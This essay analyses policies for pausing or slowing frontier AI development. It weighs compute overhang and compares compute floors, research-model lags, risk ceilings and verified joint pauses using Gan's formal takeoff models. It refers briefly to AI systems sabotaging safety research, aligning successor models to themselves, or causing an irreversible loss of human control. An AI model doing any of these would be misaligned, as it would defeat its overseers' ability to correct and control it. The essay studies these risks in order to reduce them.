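The designers of a pause can make its end less abrupt. Stein-Perlman recommends a compute ceiling that rises gradually, or safety tests for each large training run, rather than a fixed ceiling that disappears on a set date. Carlsmith argues more broadly that it is a mistake to picture one long pause after which the race resumes as before. He would require developers to meet a safety standard at each new level of capability and would keep the restrictions in force after they pass. Under such rules, the stored compute would never all become available for capability research at once.

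### Net harm, or less benefit?

People who mention overhang often don't make clear how much they are claiming. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* separates the claim that a pause does net harm from the weaker claim that it helps less than a simple estimate suggests. The weaker claim requires only that progress partly catches up after the pause, which is very likely if the pause leaves chip production alone. The stronger claim also requires that most useful safety research depends on studying models close to superhuman, and that the rebound is so fast that researchers have learned less by the time AI reaches a given level than they would have without a pause.

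A little arithmetic shows how demanding this is. Let a pause add P months before takeoff and make the takeoff S months shorter. Let v be the value to safety research of a month during takeoff, relative to a month before it. The pause then costs more research than it gains only if

v × S > P

For a two-year pause, the threshold looks like this:

| Takeoff without the pause | Takeoff after the pause | Months lost | Pause does net harm if v is above |
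|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 12 months | 24 | 1 |
| 24 months | 12 months | 12 | 2 |
| 24 months | 18 months | 6 | 4 |
| 6 months | 3 months | 3 | 8 |

In the top row, developers catch up completely, so the pause swaps two years of takeoff for two years of waiting. The overhang argument then holds if v is above one, which most researchers would accept because they would have stronger models to study and work with during takeoff. In the bottom row, takeoff would be fast even without a pause, so the pause can't shorten it much. The overhang argument is therefore strongest for people who expect a slow takeoff. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* reaches a similar conclusion. If the final stretch would otherwise last a couple of years, developers would have to use up the overhang within months, or at most a year, to deprive safety researchers of much time, and the author doubts that they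 could.

The table counts only research time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) notes that faster catch-up after a pause could also add risk, if the danger of advancing rises more than in proportion to speed. Legislators and the public also need time to adjust to each level of AI, which is a reason to set v higher than safety researchers alone would.

The result also depends on when the pause begins. If strong models already exist, the months the pause adds are about as useful as the months it removes, so v is close to one. The pause then can't reduce research time overall unless developers overshoot the old trend. This favours pausing late, but only for those confident of recognising the moment, and only if researchers may use those models during the pause. Carlsmith regards safety research on actual AI systems, including research done by AI, as the main purpose of gaining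 time.

Carlsmith lists overhang as one possible harm of restraint, but he worries more about rules that concentrate power or give authoritarian states an advantage. He thinks a delay of a few years would be worthwhile under ideal coordination. He estimates the other risks of waiting at about 0.1% a year for a global catastrophe not involving AI and 0.75% a year for an individual's death. By these estimates, delay is worthwhile if each year of it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage points.

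### The case for starting early

If a pause could trade valuable months of takeoff for less valuable months of waiting, perhaps developers should hurry instead. In 2023 this was close to OpenAI's position. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence is better than a sudden one, because people and institutions can adapt and write rules as they go. Sam Altman wrote that many at the company thought the safest combination was an early start and a slow takeoff. An early start would leave less of a compute overhang, and coordination seemed easier with short timelines, since only a handful of companies, all Western, were then at the frontier.

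A late start with an equally slow takeoff would be even better, since it adds time beforehand with no downside. The case for hurrying therefore requires both that starting late makes takeoff faster and that a company can use up the overhang by moving quickly. A company can make takeoff start earlier, but it can't choose a slow takeoff if the technology allows a fast one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reject the argument in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*. They suspect that intelligence has thresholds, as when humans evolved gradually from apes but other animals had no time to adapt to the result. An AI that needs much of the world's compute might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon let a thousand faster AIs run on the same power. And if training compute is the scarce resource, the chips can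 run many copies of an AI once its training ends, so this kind of overhang appears however early a company starts. A reader of *Cruxes for overhang* guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 GPUs to train but only about eight to run, which would allow more than 1,000 copies.

Yudkowsky and Soares also object that a steady supply of smarter models doesn't by itself teach anyone how to make AI safe, and that Altman went on to build dramatically more computing hardware. The build-out doesn't show whether the original reasoning was sound, but it does show a practical weakness in hurrying, because success with early models attracts money for chips and can increase the stock of compute that hurrying was supposed to keep small.

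OpenAI's position has changed considerably since 2023. In August 2026, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to deploy, and was keeping its largest planned training run on hold. A month later, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

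## A mathematical model of one developer under different rules

Whether rapid catch-up after a pause is dangerous depends on the source of the risk. If the risk comes from having powerful, poorly controlled models in use, a quick passage through takeoff is safer. If it comes from each jump to a stronger model, speed may make no difference or may make things worse. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan includes both kinds of risk in a model of a single AI developer and compares six rules, most of them from AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals. Contrary to the overhang argument, a pause in this model can lower the risk even if nobody learns anything during it, because the developer catches up quickly afterwards.

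### Compute, capability and safety knowledge

The developer's compute doubles every six months, whatever the rules are. Without regulation, 50% of it goes to capability research, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research.

Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of takeoff to 1 at the end, and grows each month by

growth in F = φ(F) × √(compute used for capability research)

Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so four times the compute doubles it. The term φ(F) represents how much AI helps AI research, and it rises tenfold over the takeoff. Together, growing compute and better AI make research 28 times as fast by the end. A developer at full speed takes 15 months to cover the first half of the range and three months to cover the second.

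Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that makes every later model less dangerous. If s is the share of compute in safety research, knowledge grows at this multiple of its usual rate:

½ + ½√(s ÷ 0.05)

Half of a developer's usual learning comes from studying the models it has deployed, which needs no dedicated compute. The other half comes from compute used for safety research, which has diminishing returns, so moving all compute there makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

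### State hazard and step hazard

Capability and safety knowledge together determine the monthly danger of catastrophe, which Gan defines as an irreversible loss of human control over AI:

hazard per month = [h(F) + k(F) × growth in F] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the state hazard, the danger per month of having a model of a given capability in use. The term k(F) is the step hazard, the danger of advancing to a stronger model, per unit of capability gained. Bostrom introduced this distinction in *Superintelligence*, and Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that Ord calls step hazard "transition risk". Each additional 0.69 of safety knowledge, S, halves both hazards.

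The cumulative hazard, H, is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.386 means a 75% chance of catastrophe.

If a developer advances at half speed, it spends twice as long at each level of capability and incurs twice the state hazard there. The step hazard doesn't change, because half as much per month for twice as many months comes to the same total. Slowing down therefore adds danger unless people use the extra time to learn something. Gan's formulas give this path at full speed:

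| Month | Capability | Hazard per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.035 |
| 15 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| 18 | 1.00 | 1.20 |

A hazard of 1.20 that lasted a month would mean about a 70% chance of catastrophe in that month. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months, so the timing of a delay matters a great deal.

### The inputs are judgements

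All of these inputs are illustrative rather than measured. The 18-month takeoff, the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and the roughly 40% chance under good regulation come from an example by AI Futures Project. Gan chose the tenfold rise in research productivity and the equal split between state and step hazard.

The productivity of safety research is the least certain input, because nobody has measured how much a month of it reduces later danger. Gan infers it from the 40% figure by assuming that good regulation amounts to a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff, during which compute doesn't grow. For that pause to bring the probability down from 75% to 40%, each month of ordinary safety research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. The model therefore shows what follows if safety research works about as well as AI Futures Project's example implies, and what follows if it doesn't,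 but it can't show which is true.

Other forecasters give much lower probabilities of catastrophe. Gan cites an estimate of 25% by 2100 from the group Samotsvety, and medians of 5% to 10% from surveys of AI researchers. Lower probabilities shrink the effects of all the rules, but which rules help depends more on safety productivity than on these probabilities.

### The rules

AI Futures Project listed four options, and Gan adds two variants that isolate the effect of moving compute into safety research.

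| Rule | Original proposal | Gan's setting |
|---|---|---|
| All-inference pause | All compute serves customers | 12 months, from month 10 |
| Pause with safety research | Gan's variant | Capability research stops for 12 months from month 1.5, and its compute goes to safety research |
| Compute floors | At least 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research | 25% for safety research, 7.7% left for capability research |
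| Safety floor | Gan's variant | Compute moves from customers to safety research, and capability research continues as before |
| Research-model lag | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months ago | 21 months |
| Monthly ceiling | At most 1% existential risk per company per month | About 1.6% per company |

Gan sets every rule so that the longest delay in reaching any level of capability is one year, except for the safety floor, which causes no delay. AI Futures Project thinks a rival country would need roughly a year to catch up.

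To enforce the floors, AI Futures Project would have auditors check that each company publishes its code and results, with limited exceptions, because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. A company that used the compute reserved for safety on capability research would fund all of the work but share the benefit with its competitors. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them.

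The ceiling needs much more judgement. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the danger of each company's plans for the coming period, and the government would enforce a limit on a weighted average of their estimates. AI Futures Project thinks this would be the best regime if governments ran it well. The group would start with a pause as a stopgap, then move to either the floors or the lag, and introduce the ceiling once competent assessors exist.

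### A pause during which nobody learns anything

Suppose safety research achieves nothing, so S stays at zero. Gan rescales the hazards to keep the probability of catastrophe at full speed at 75%. A pause still changes the cumulative hazard in two ways:

change in H = (length of pause × h of the paused model) − (state hazard saved by faster progress afterwards)

The waiting term for a 12-month pause at the start is only 0.0282, which is 12 times the first model's state hazard of 0.00235 a month.

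The saving is much larger. Compute quadruples during the year, so research resumes at twice its original speed and the developer spends half as long at the first levels of capability. This advantage shrinks, because a year's head start in compute matters less once the total has grown. Written out, the share of time saved at each level is

C ÷ (e^(γt) + C)

where t is the month in which the developer would have reached that level at full speed, and γ, about 0.058, is the monthly growth rate of research speed due to compute alone. C measures the research capacity that the pause forgoes, and equals 1 for a 12-month pause at the start. At t = 0 the formula gives a half, and at t = 18 about 26%. Multiplying these shares by the state hazard at each level and adding up gives a saving of 0.201.

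H therefore falls by 0.173, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 70.3%. The remaining development takes about 11 months instead of 18, so takeoff ends only five months later than without the pause.

A later pause removes about as much danger as an earlier one but adds more, because the developer waits with a more dangerous model in use. By month 12.8 the state hazard is nearly ten times its starting level, and a year of waiting adds as much danger as the faster progress removes. A pause that begins after that raises the risk, by 7.7 points if it begins at month 15. Capability at month 12.8 is only about a third of the way along the scale, so officials who waited until AI was clearly approaching the level of top experts would act too late.

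The overhang makes the early pause beneficial. If chip production stopped along with training, the catch-up saving would vanish, and the pause would raise the probability by about 0.7 points.

This strange result depends on the danger ending when takeoff does. Gan assumes this because a top-expert AI that is still under control might help align its successors. If the most capable models stay dangerous, reaching them sooner does not end the danger. The size of the effect also depends on the 75% convention. With the hazards that Gan originally fitted, catastrophe is 99.6% likely without any safety knowledge, and the same pause lowers that by less than half a percentage point.

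### Floors and the lag in the same case

When safety research does nothing, the compute floors raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. They cut the share of compute in capability research from 50% to 7.7%, which makes research about 2.5 times slower for a given stock of compute. Takeoff therefore lasts 30 months instead of 18, and state hazard rises because the developer spends longer at every level. The increase is limited because most of the extra time comes early. The first levels take 2.5 times as long as at full speed, but the last take only about 27% longer, since compute has had longer to grow.

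The research-model lag raises the probability by 16.8 points for the same maximum delay. It slows research in proportion to how far the newest model is ahead of the one researchers may use. At month 12 of the full-speed path, a nine-month-old model is 56% as useful for research as the newest one, but by month 18 it is only about 15% as useful. The lag therefore causes most of its delay near the end, when each month is most dangerous. Gan had to set the lag at 21 months to produce a year's delay, so the nine-month version that AI Futures Project proposed would probably do less harm in this case.

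The safety floor changes nothing here, because it doesn't slow development. Customers simply lose compute to research that doesn't work.

### If safety research works

With safety research at its fitted productivity, all six rules lower the risk. Gan then tests this result under nine other assumptions about safety research and later danger. Three set research productivity to a quarter, a half or one and a half times the fitted value. In four others, productivity triples as models improve, half of all safety knowledge becomes obsolete over the takeoff, learning grows with total safety compute, or a fifth of safety compute also advances capability. The last two add danger after takeoff. Gan adjusts the rules each time so that they cause the same delay, and keeps the full-speed probability at 75%.

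| Rule | Fall in probability, main scenario (points) | Range across the ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors | 58.6 | 15.3 to 70.9 |
| Pause with safety research | 54.8 | 20.8 to 67.8 |
| Safety floor | 29.1 | 7.4 to 43.7 |
| All-inference pause | 12.3 | 6.4 to 16.7 |
| Monthly ceiling | 10.5 | −24.5 to 73.7 |
| Research-model lag | 6.8 | −12.1 to 36.0 |

A negative number means that the rule raises the risk. Only the ceiling and the lag ever do so, and both delay development late.

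In Gan's model, a limit on monthly danger can raise the total danger. The simulated developer runs at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, around month 13, then slows just enough to stay under it and moves the spare compute into safety research. If that research is weak, the developer spends years close to the limit with a dangerous model in use. At a quarter of the fitted research productivity, the original ceiling causes a delay of 52 months and raises the probability of catastrophe by 20.1 percentage points.

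The increase depends partly on what "weak research" means. Gan's main comparison holds the full-speed risk at 75%, so the models must be less dangerous when research is weaker. If the models are as dangerous as before, halving productivity raises the full-speed risk to 93.5%, and the ceiling lowers it to 88.1%. The delay is then nearly 33 months, well over the permitted year.

The simulation is also an unfair test of the regime that AI Futures Project has in mind, where a company could stay under the limit by switching off a misaligned model, paying for closer monitoring or choosing a safer but less efficient design. Gan's developer can only slow down and do more safety research. The poor results are a good argument against a company meeting a ceiling at the last moment, but a much weaker argument against having a ceiling.

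### Is it better to delay early or late?

The lag delays development most when takeoff is fast, which AI Futures Project counts as an advantage. A larger delay isn't necessarily more beneficial, but AI Futures Project assumes it is because it thinks time is most valuable late in takeoff, when going too fast is riskiest and smarter AI can help with alignment and governance. It criticises constant compute floors because most of the time they add comes at low capability.

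In Gan's main scenario, early time is worth more. The value of an extra month is

(knowledge gained in the month × hazard still to come) − state hazard of waiting

At the start, with the usual share of compute in safety research, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117 of cumulative hazard saved. The value falls as takeoff proceeds, because less danger remains for new knowledge to reduce and waiting becomes more dangerous. It turns negative at month 15.9. (This calculation leaves out any catch-up from growing compute.)

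AI Futures Project's point about smarter AI is, in effect, that safety research becomes more productive over time. The main scenario assumes it does not. When Gan lets productivity triple during takeoff, the lag's benefit rises from 6.8 points to 18.9. It reaches 36 points if learning grows with total safety compute. Late delay also does better if danger continues after takeoff, because knowledge gained at the end then protects people for longer.

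Delaying a pause isn't always worthwhile, even if safety research becomes more productive in the meantime. Gan compares different start dates for a 12-month pause with safety research, after which the developer returns to its original pace. Starting immediately is best even if research productivity triples. If half of the knowledge also becomes obsolete, the best start is month 9.2, but waiting until then reduces risk by only about three more points (47.9 rather than 44.8). A government unsure which assumption holds would lose little by pausing early.

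Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) reaches a conclusion closer to AI Futures Project's. For many settings of his models, the best course is to move quickly to very capable AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. He considers the interests of people alive today, many of whom would die of other causes during a long delay, so he counts a harm from early waiting that Gan leaves out.

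The lag's low score isn't a clean test of late delay either, because compute floors raise safety research from 5% to 25% of compute, while the lag leaves it at 5%. The safety floor achieves about half of the compute floors' benefit without delaying anything, so much of the gap between the compute floors and the lag isn't due to timing. AI Futures Project suggests that a lag could be combined with a minimum for safety research, but Gan doesn't test that combination.

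Gan's hazard equation also leaves out one of the lag's main purposes. AI Futures Project wants the lag to delay the point at which AI can sabotage research or align the next model to itself. In the equation, danger depends on the newest model's capability, regardless of which model is doing the research. If sabotage by AIs doing research is a large part of the danger, the equation underestimates the lag's benefit.

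### Changing the length of takeoff

Gan repeats the main calculations for a 36-month takeoff, which is slow compared with AI Futures Project's published forecasts, whose medians run from 9 to 18 months. Gan gives no results for a takeoff shorter than 18 months, but the same formulas can produce them for pauses and floors. The nine-month column below is calculated from Gan's other inputs, again on the assumption that safety research has no effect.

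| | 9 months | 18 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month pause at the start | −5.4 points | −4.7 points | −2.3 points |
| Latest start at which a 12-month pause lowers risk | Month 4.8 | Month 12.8 | Month 30.0 |
| Compute floors that cost a year | +11 points | +5.4 points | +1.7 points |
| Research-model lag that costs a year | Not calculated | +16.8 points | +14.5 points |

None of these effects changes sign in a fast takeoff, but each month of delay without learning does more harm because the same total danger falls within fewer months. The window for a useful pause also shrinks faster than the takeoff itself, from more than four fifths of a 36-month takeoff to only about half of a nine-month one.

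The monthly ceiling is the exception. With research at half the fitted productivity, it raises the probability of catastrophe by 6.6 percentage points in an 18-month takeoff and lowers it by 0.3 points in a 36-month one. It is therefore speed-dependent in the plain sense, though only barely. With research at a quarter of the fitted productivity, it raises the probability of catastrophe at both lengths.

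A slower takeoff also strengthens the case for waiting if knowledge becomes obsolete. If half of it becomes obsolete and productivity stays constant, a slower takeoff moves the best date for a pause with safety research from month 2.1 to month 21.3. Even then, choosing the best date improves the result by only about one point.

These comparisons can't show whether slow takeoff is safer, because Gan fixes the full-speed risk at 75% for both lengths, which cancels out the benefit of the extra research time. They do show that the sign of a rule's effect depends more on safety productivity than on takeoff speed, so a regulator who knew the speed exactly would still not know whether the floors help or harm.

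### If faster steps are more dangerous

The benefit of catching up quickly depends on the assumption that step hazard per month is proportional to speed. More generally, it could be

step hazard per month = k(F) × (growth in F)^ζ

Gan's model has ζ = 1, so doubling the speed doubles the danger per month but halves the number of months, leaving the total hazard of the step unchanged. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed makes each month four times as dangerous, and the total hazard doubles.

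The general form comes from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), which studies technological progress as a whole. They find that when danger comes only from developing new technology and policy doesn't respond, faster progress lowers total risk if ζ is below one, makes no difference if ζ is one, and raises total risk if ζ is above one. In a later version of the paper (2025), they conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high, partly because richer societies will pay more for safety. That effect has little time to operate in a takeoff lasting months.

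Overhang becomes dangerous again once ζ is high enough. With a 12-month pause at the start and safety research still achieving nothing, faster progress after the pause adds about 0.29 of step hazard at ζ = 2, more than the 0.173 that the pause would otherwise remove. The pause then raises the probability of catastrophe by about 2.7 percentage points instead of lowering it by 4.7. Its effect changes sign at a ζ of roughly 1.6. The threshold is that high because the developer is twice as fast just after the pause but only about 35% faster at the end, where most of the danger is.

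Nobody has measured ζ for AI. It could well be above one, since rapid steps leave less time to test each model before it helps build the next, and several unfamiliar problems may appear together. But it could also be lower, because some precautions cover many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of monitoring wastewater for new diseases, which reduces the danger from each biological experiment no matter how many are under way.

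Fast catch-up has another drawback when safety research works, because it leaves less time to learn at each level. In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe after a pause with safety research is 20% if the developer resumes with its full share of compute and 15% if it returns to the original pace, although the two pauses also start six weeks apart.

### Learning first, then keeping the old pace

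A developer can avoid the sprint by holding down capability research after the pause. Gan calls the fullest version of this "learn-then-replay". The developer devotes all its compute to safety research for a year, then follows the path it would have taken without the pause, exactly 12 months late. Because compute has quadrupled, following that path takes only 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and the rest still goes to safety research. The developer crosses each level at its original speed, so step hazard doesn't rise, whatever ζ is.

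Gan designed learn-then-replay to show when a government can promise both a monthly ceiling and a maximum delay. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers must halve it almost six times. At the fitted productivity, with all compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. An 18-month takeoff plus a year's delay allows 30 months. If safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value, no policy can meet both limits. Learn-then-replay meets both at 0.69 times or more. Gan leaves open whether any policy can do so between those values.

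At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and at the fitted productivity it leaves a 2% chance. The simulated developer that slows down only when it reaches the same ceiling leaves a 64.5% chance. The risk is lower under the policy because the developer learns early and keeps most of its compute in safety research throughout.

The loss is severe for a business. Customers get nothing for 30 months, which removes 13% of the value of five years' services and all of the value of the first two years'. If the regulator can be sure that productivity is at least the fitted value, it can use a version with seven and a half months of learning, which loses 4.1% over five years and leaves an 8% risk. In a 36-month takeoff, the full version works at a slightly lower productivity, 0.59, but the five-year loss rises to 43% because customers wait four years.

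These results depend on early safety research remaining useful for much stronger models. If half of that knowledge becomes obsolete during takeoff, learn-then-replay can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 1.07 times as productive as the fitted value. The policy would then fail to keep both even under the assumptions about safety research in AI Futures Project's example.

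## Models with a rival country or company

Closing to customers for 30 months is even harder to accept if a competitor, perhaps a foreign one, keeps developing AI in the meantime. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a second country to the single-developer model. The second country starts six months behind the leader and never slows down. In this model, some rules that make the leader's AI safer raise the risk to the world as a whole. A pause that both countries join becomes harder to keep the longer it lasts.

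### How long a halted leader stays ahead

The follower does its own research and also picks up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the capability gap each month:

follower's monthly progress = own research + 0.106 × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

At first, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, the gap narrows and the follower has less to copy. It then depends on its own research, which is 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability and date. The follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

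Both the 81% and the 12 months rest on estimates. AI Futures Project estimated that the United States leads China by four to eight months, and that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Gan chose the two sources of progress to fit a six-month lead and a one-year catch-up. In a simpler version of the model with constant research speed, diffusion's share is 94% for a four-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead.

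The split matters because a country can try to prevent copying. If better security halved the diffusion rate, the follower would need 14.9 months to catch up, compared with six months for a follower that kept pace entirely through its own research.

### Domestic rules that raise global risk

The table gives the chance that either country's AI causes a catastrophe if the leader adopts one of the rules from the single-developer model while the follower keeps racing. Gan's main case assumes that the danger ends everywhere once one country completes takeoff, perhaps because the winner stops the other's programme. In the last column, the follower continues until it completes its own takeoff.

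| Leader's rule | Global risk if the first finisher ends the danger | Part that comes from the follower's AI | Global risk if the follower also finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 10 points | 94% |
| Compute floors, 5% left for capability research | 41% | 31 points | 86% |
| Safety floor | 57% | 16 points | 99% |
| All-inference pause | 71% | 18 points | 96% |
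| Research-model lag | 87% | 36 points | 97% |
| Monthly ceiling | 97% | 47 points | 99% |

The ceiling and the lag both modestly lower the risk from the leader's own AI but raise the global risk, because they hold the leader back late in takeoff. That gives the follower time to nearly catch up at high capability. Gan assumes the follower learns about safety only half as fast, so two countries end up with very dangerous AI in use instead of one.

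A leader that pauses early loses its whole lead, but it does so while AI is not yet capable enough to pose much danger. When it resumes, its stored compute and faster research put it ahead again.

Compute floors lengthen the leader's takeoff by about 15 months, but they add most of that delay early and the follower never catches up, so they still roughly halve the global risk. The floors' extra safety research also contributes, since by itself it would lower the global risk to 57%. The best constant limit on capability research alone would lower it to the same level.

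In the last column, where the follower finishes regardless, the ceiling makes no visible difference to the risk and the lag lowers it slightly. The finding that these rules raise global risk therefore depends on assuming that the first finisher ends the danger. Compute floors do better than both rules with or without that assumption. The early pause is best in one of the two cases but does worse than the floors in the other.

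When both countries finish, the follower's safety research matters a lot. If the follower adopted half of the leader's safety progress, compute floors with 7.7% for capability research would lower the global risk to 35%. This is a good reason to publish safety results even if a rival reads them.

AI Futures Project generally prefers delay late in takeoff, except when companies can't prevent theft or distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In that case, spending more time at low capability leaves competitors less to take. It also argues that American companies' security is so weak that racing could give China superhuman AI almost at once. Slowing down while security improves might even increase the American lead. In Gan's model, the follower copies at a fixed rate, so the model leaves out this possible benefit.

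### Why a joint pause gets harder to keep

If both countries pause and continue safety research, neither has to worry about an open rival, and they can wait longer. In Gan's main case, a 12-month joint pause leaves a global risk of 27% and a 24-month one leaves 7%. (If the first finisher doesn't end the danger, the 24-month figure is 79%.)

Either country could cheat, though. The visible gap between them stays the same during the pause, but their compute keeps growing, so a secret programme progresses faster the later it starts. The follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months if it cheated after one year, and 5.74 months if it cheated after two. Inspectors who take 10 months to discover a breach would therefore find it before the follower caught up if the cheating began at the start, but not if it began a year later.

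Gan uses a small game to estimate when this ends cooperation. Each government gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one advances secretly and its rival doesn't respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. If the rival finds out in time, it restarts and both get 1.0.

Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches 32%, because 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 is about 2.5. With m discoveries per month on average and w months in which to respond, the chance of discovery is 1 − e^(−mw), so deterrence requires

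m × w ≥ ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) = 0.383

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and cooperating raises it by 1.5, so neither country will accept an m above 0.056. With m that low, the countries need at least 6.89 months in which to respond. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would lower each country's payoff by more than cooperating raises it.

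A 32% chance of discovery is a low standard. It makes cheating unattractive on average, but a government that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. Cutting that to 10% would take six times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for even on the first day.

No evidence guides the payoffs or the monitoring cost, and month 18.9 moves a long way when they change:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause is workable |
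|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never workable |
| Both countries do equal, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never workable |
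| Takeoff lasts 36 months | 19.1 |

The game applies to a 36-month pause only until month 31.8, because after that the scheduled restart comes before a cheater could catch up. Cheaper monitoring also helps closely matched rivals. A follower with the leader's compute would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too soon for an agreement at the original monitoring cost. At half that cost, catching up need only take 3.45 months, so an agreement could at least begin.

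Equal safety research makes cooperation more valuable. It lowers the risk under a 36-month joint pause by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the game's assumed risk under cooperation, which raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research adds more than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

The direction of the result is much more certain than the date. As long as compute grows while capability stays fixed, a secret programme gets faster, whatever the payoffs. If neither country could add compute, the time to respond would stop shrinking. A five-year pause, such as the one in AI Futures Project's Plan A, therefore needs terms that tighten over time or a way to limit compute.

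It is less clear that being overtaken would matter. In Gan's simulation, a leader that ignored the breach and waited out the 36 months would lose its lead but still complete takeoff first, in month 39.6. The game therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to coerce its rival.

The threat to restart may also not be credible. The game assumes that a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. If governments believed the simulation's figure of 80%, a leader that discovered a breach would rather keep waiting than join the race, and no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. Six months of safety research would lower the risk enough to make the threat credible, and the pause would then be workable from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If a race carried only a 25% risk, cooperation would be worth so little that the agreement would fail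 almost immediately at the original monitoring cost.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a different result with a model of two companies, in which greater danger makes restraint easier because a company that abandons it also endangers itself. Disaster becomes possible when the leading AI moves ahead of a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate. If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is in a middle range, they may either race or hold back. If it is high, permanent all-out racing is no longer an equilibrium.

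In both models, secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. When Fudenberg and Koh let companies hide internal progress for a fixed time, restraint in the middle range survives only if that time is short enough, because a longer delay lets a cheater build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

Real monitoring could fall well short of what these models assume. In Gan's model, inspectors never raise a false alarm, and both governments accept their findings. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify international AI agreements, relies on a single analysis for its claim that a facility can be detected at the scale of 10,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip. It also lists deliberate concealment among the problems that need more study.

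### What a slower or faster takeoff changes

Doubling the length of takeoff to 36 months barely changes when the workable period ends, partly because Gan resets the follower in each case so that it is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. The comparison shows that growth in compute, rather than the length of takeoff, drives the decline from that starting point. It can't show whether a fast takeoff would leave less time to respond from the beginning.

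A pause of a given length does less good in the slower case. After a 36-month joint pause, the global risk is 10.3%, compared with 2.3% in the faster case. Of that 10.3%, 8.9 percentage points come from the follower, whose safety research is slower than the leader's. If their safety research were equal, the total would fall to 1.5%. If only the leader pauses, the risk is 49% in the slower case and 29% in the faster one, and the best time to start the pause is month 14.8 in the slower case and the first day in the faster one.

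The evidence on faster takeoffs is only indirect. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) simulates two economies over 20 years to see when an early lead in AI fades and when it compounds. The lead fades in only about a fifth of the runs. In 96% of the runs where the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's, a technological lead feeds its own growth, as in an intelligence explosion.

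Sytsma then lets the follower respond once the leader is five times as rich. The strongest measures, which restrict the leader's access to advanced chips and infrastructure, prevent the hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without an explosion but only 12% of cases with one. These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, which put self-reinforcing technology into more than 60% of all runs, so they aren't forecasts. The model measures income over years and leaves out loss of control. Still, it gives some reason to think that a country waiting for clear proof of a rival's breakout has a much worse chance if takeoff is fast.

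### Companies that race each other

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) applies the same takeoff model to three equal companies within one country. Each chooses what fixed share of its compute to use for capability research. A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

The racing companies put 50% of their compute into capability research, complete takeoff in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint value would cut that share to 0.06%, lengthen takeoff to 69 months and lower the risk to 6%. If the rule could delay takeoff by at most a year, the risk would be 47%.

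The companies race because the benefits of delay go mostly to others. For the industry as a whole, waiting another month is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A single racing company needs a reduction of 0.083, about 33 times as much, because it counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds and waiting sets it back in the race for the prize.

If Gan removes the contest first, this closes 91% of the gap between the two risks. If each company already counts all the danger it adds, removing the contest closes only 39% of the gap, for an average of 65%. With a full-speed risk of 25% instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%, but a common rule still lowers the risk to 3.8%.

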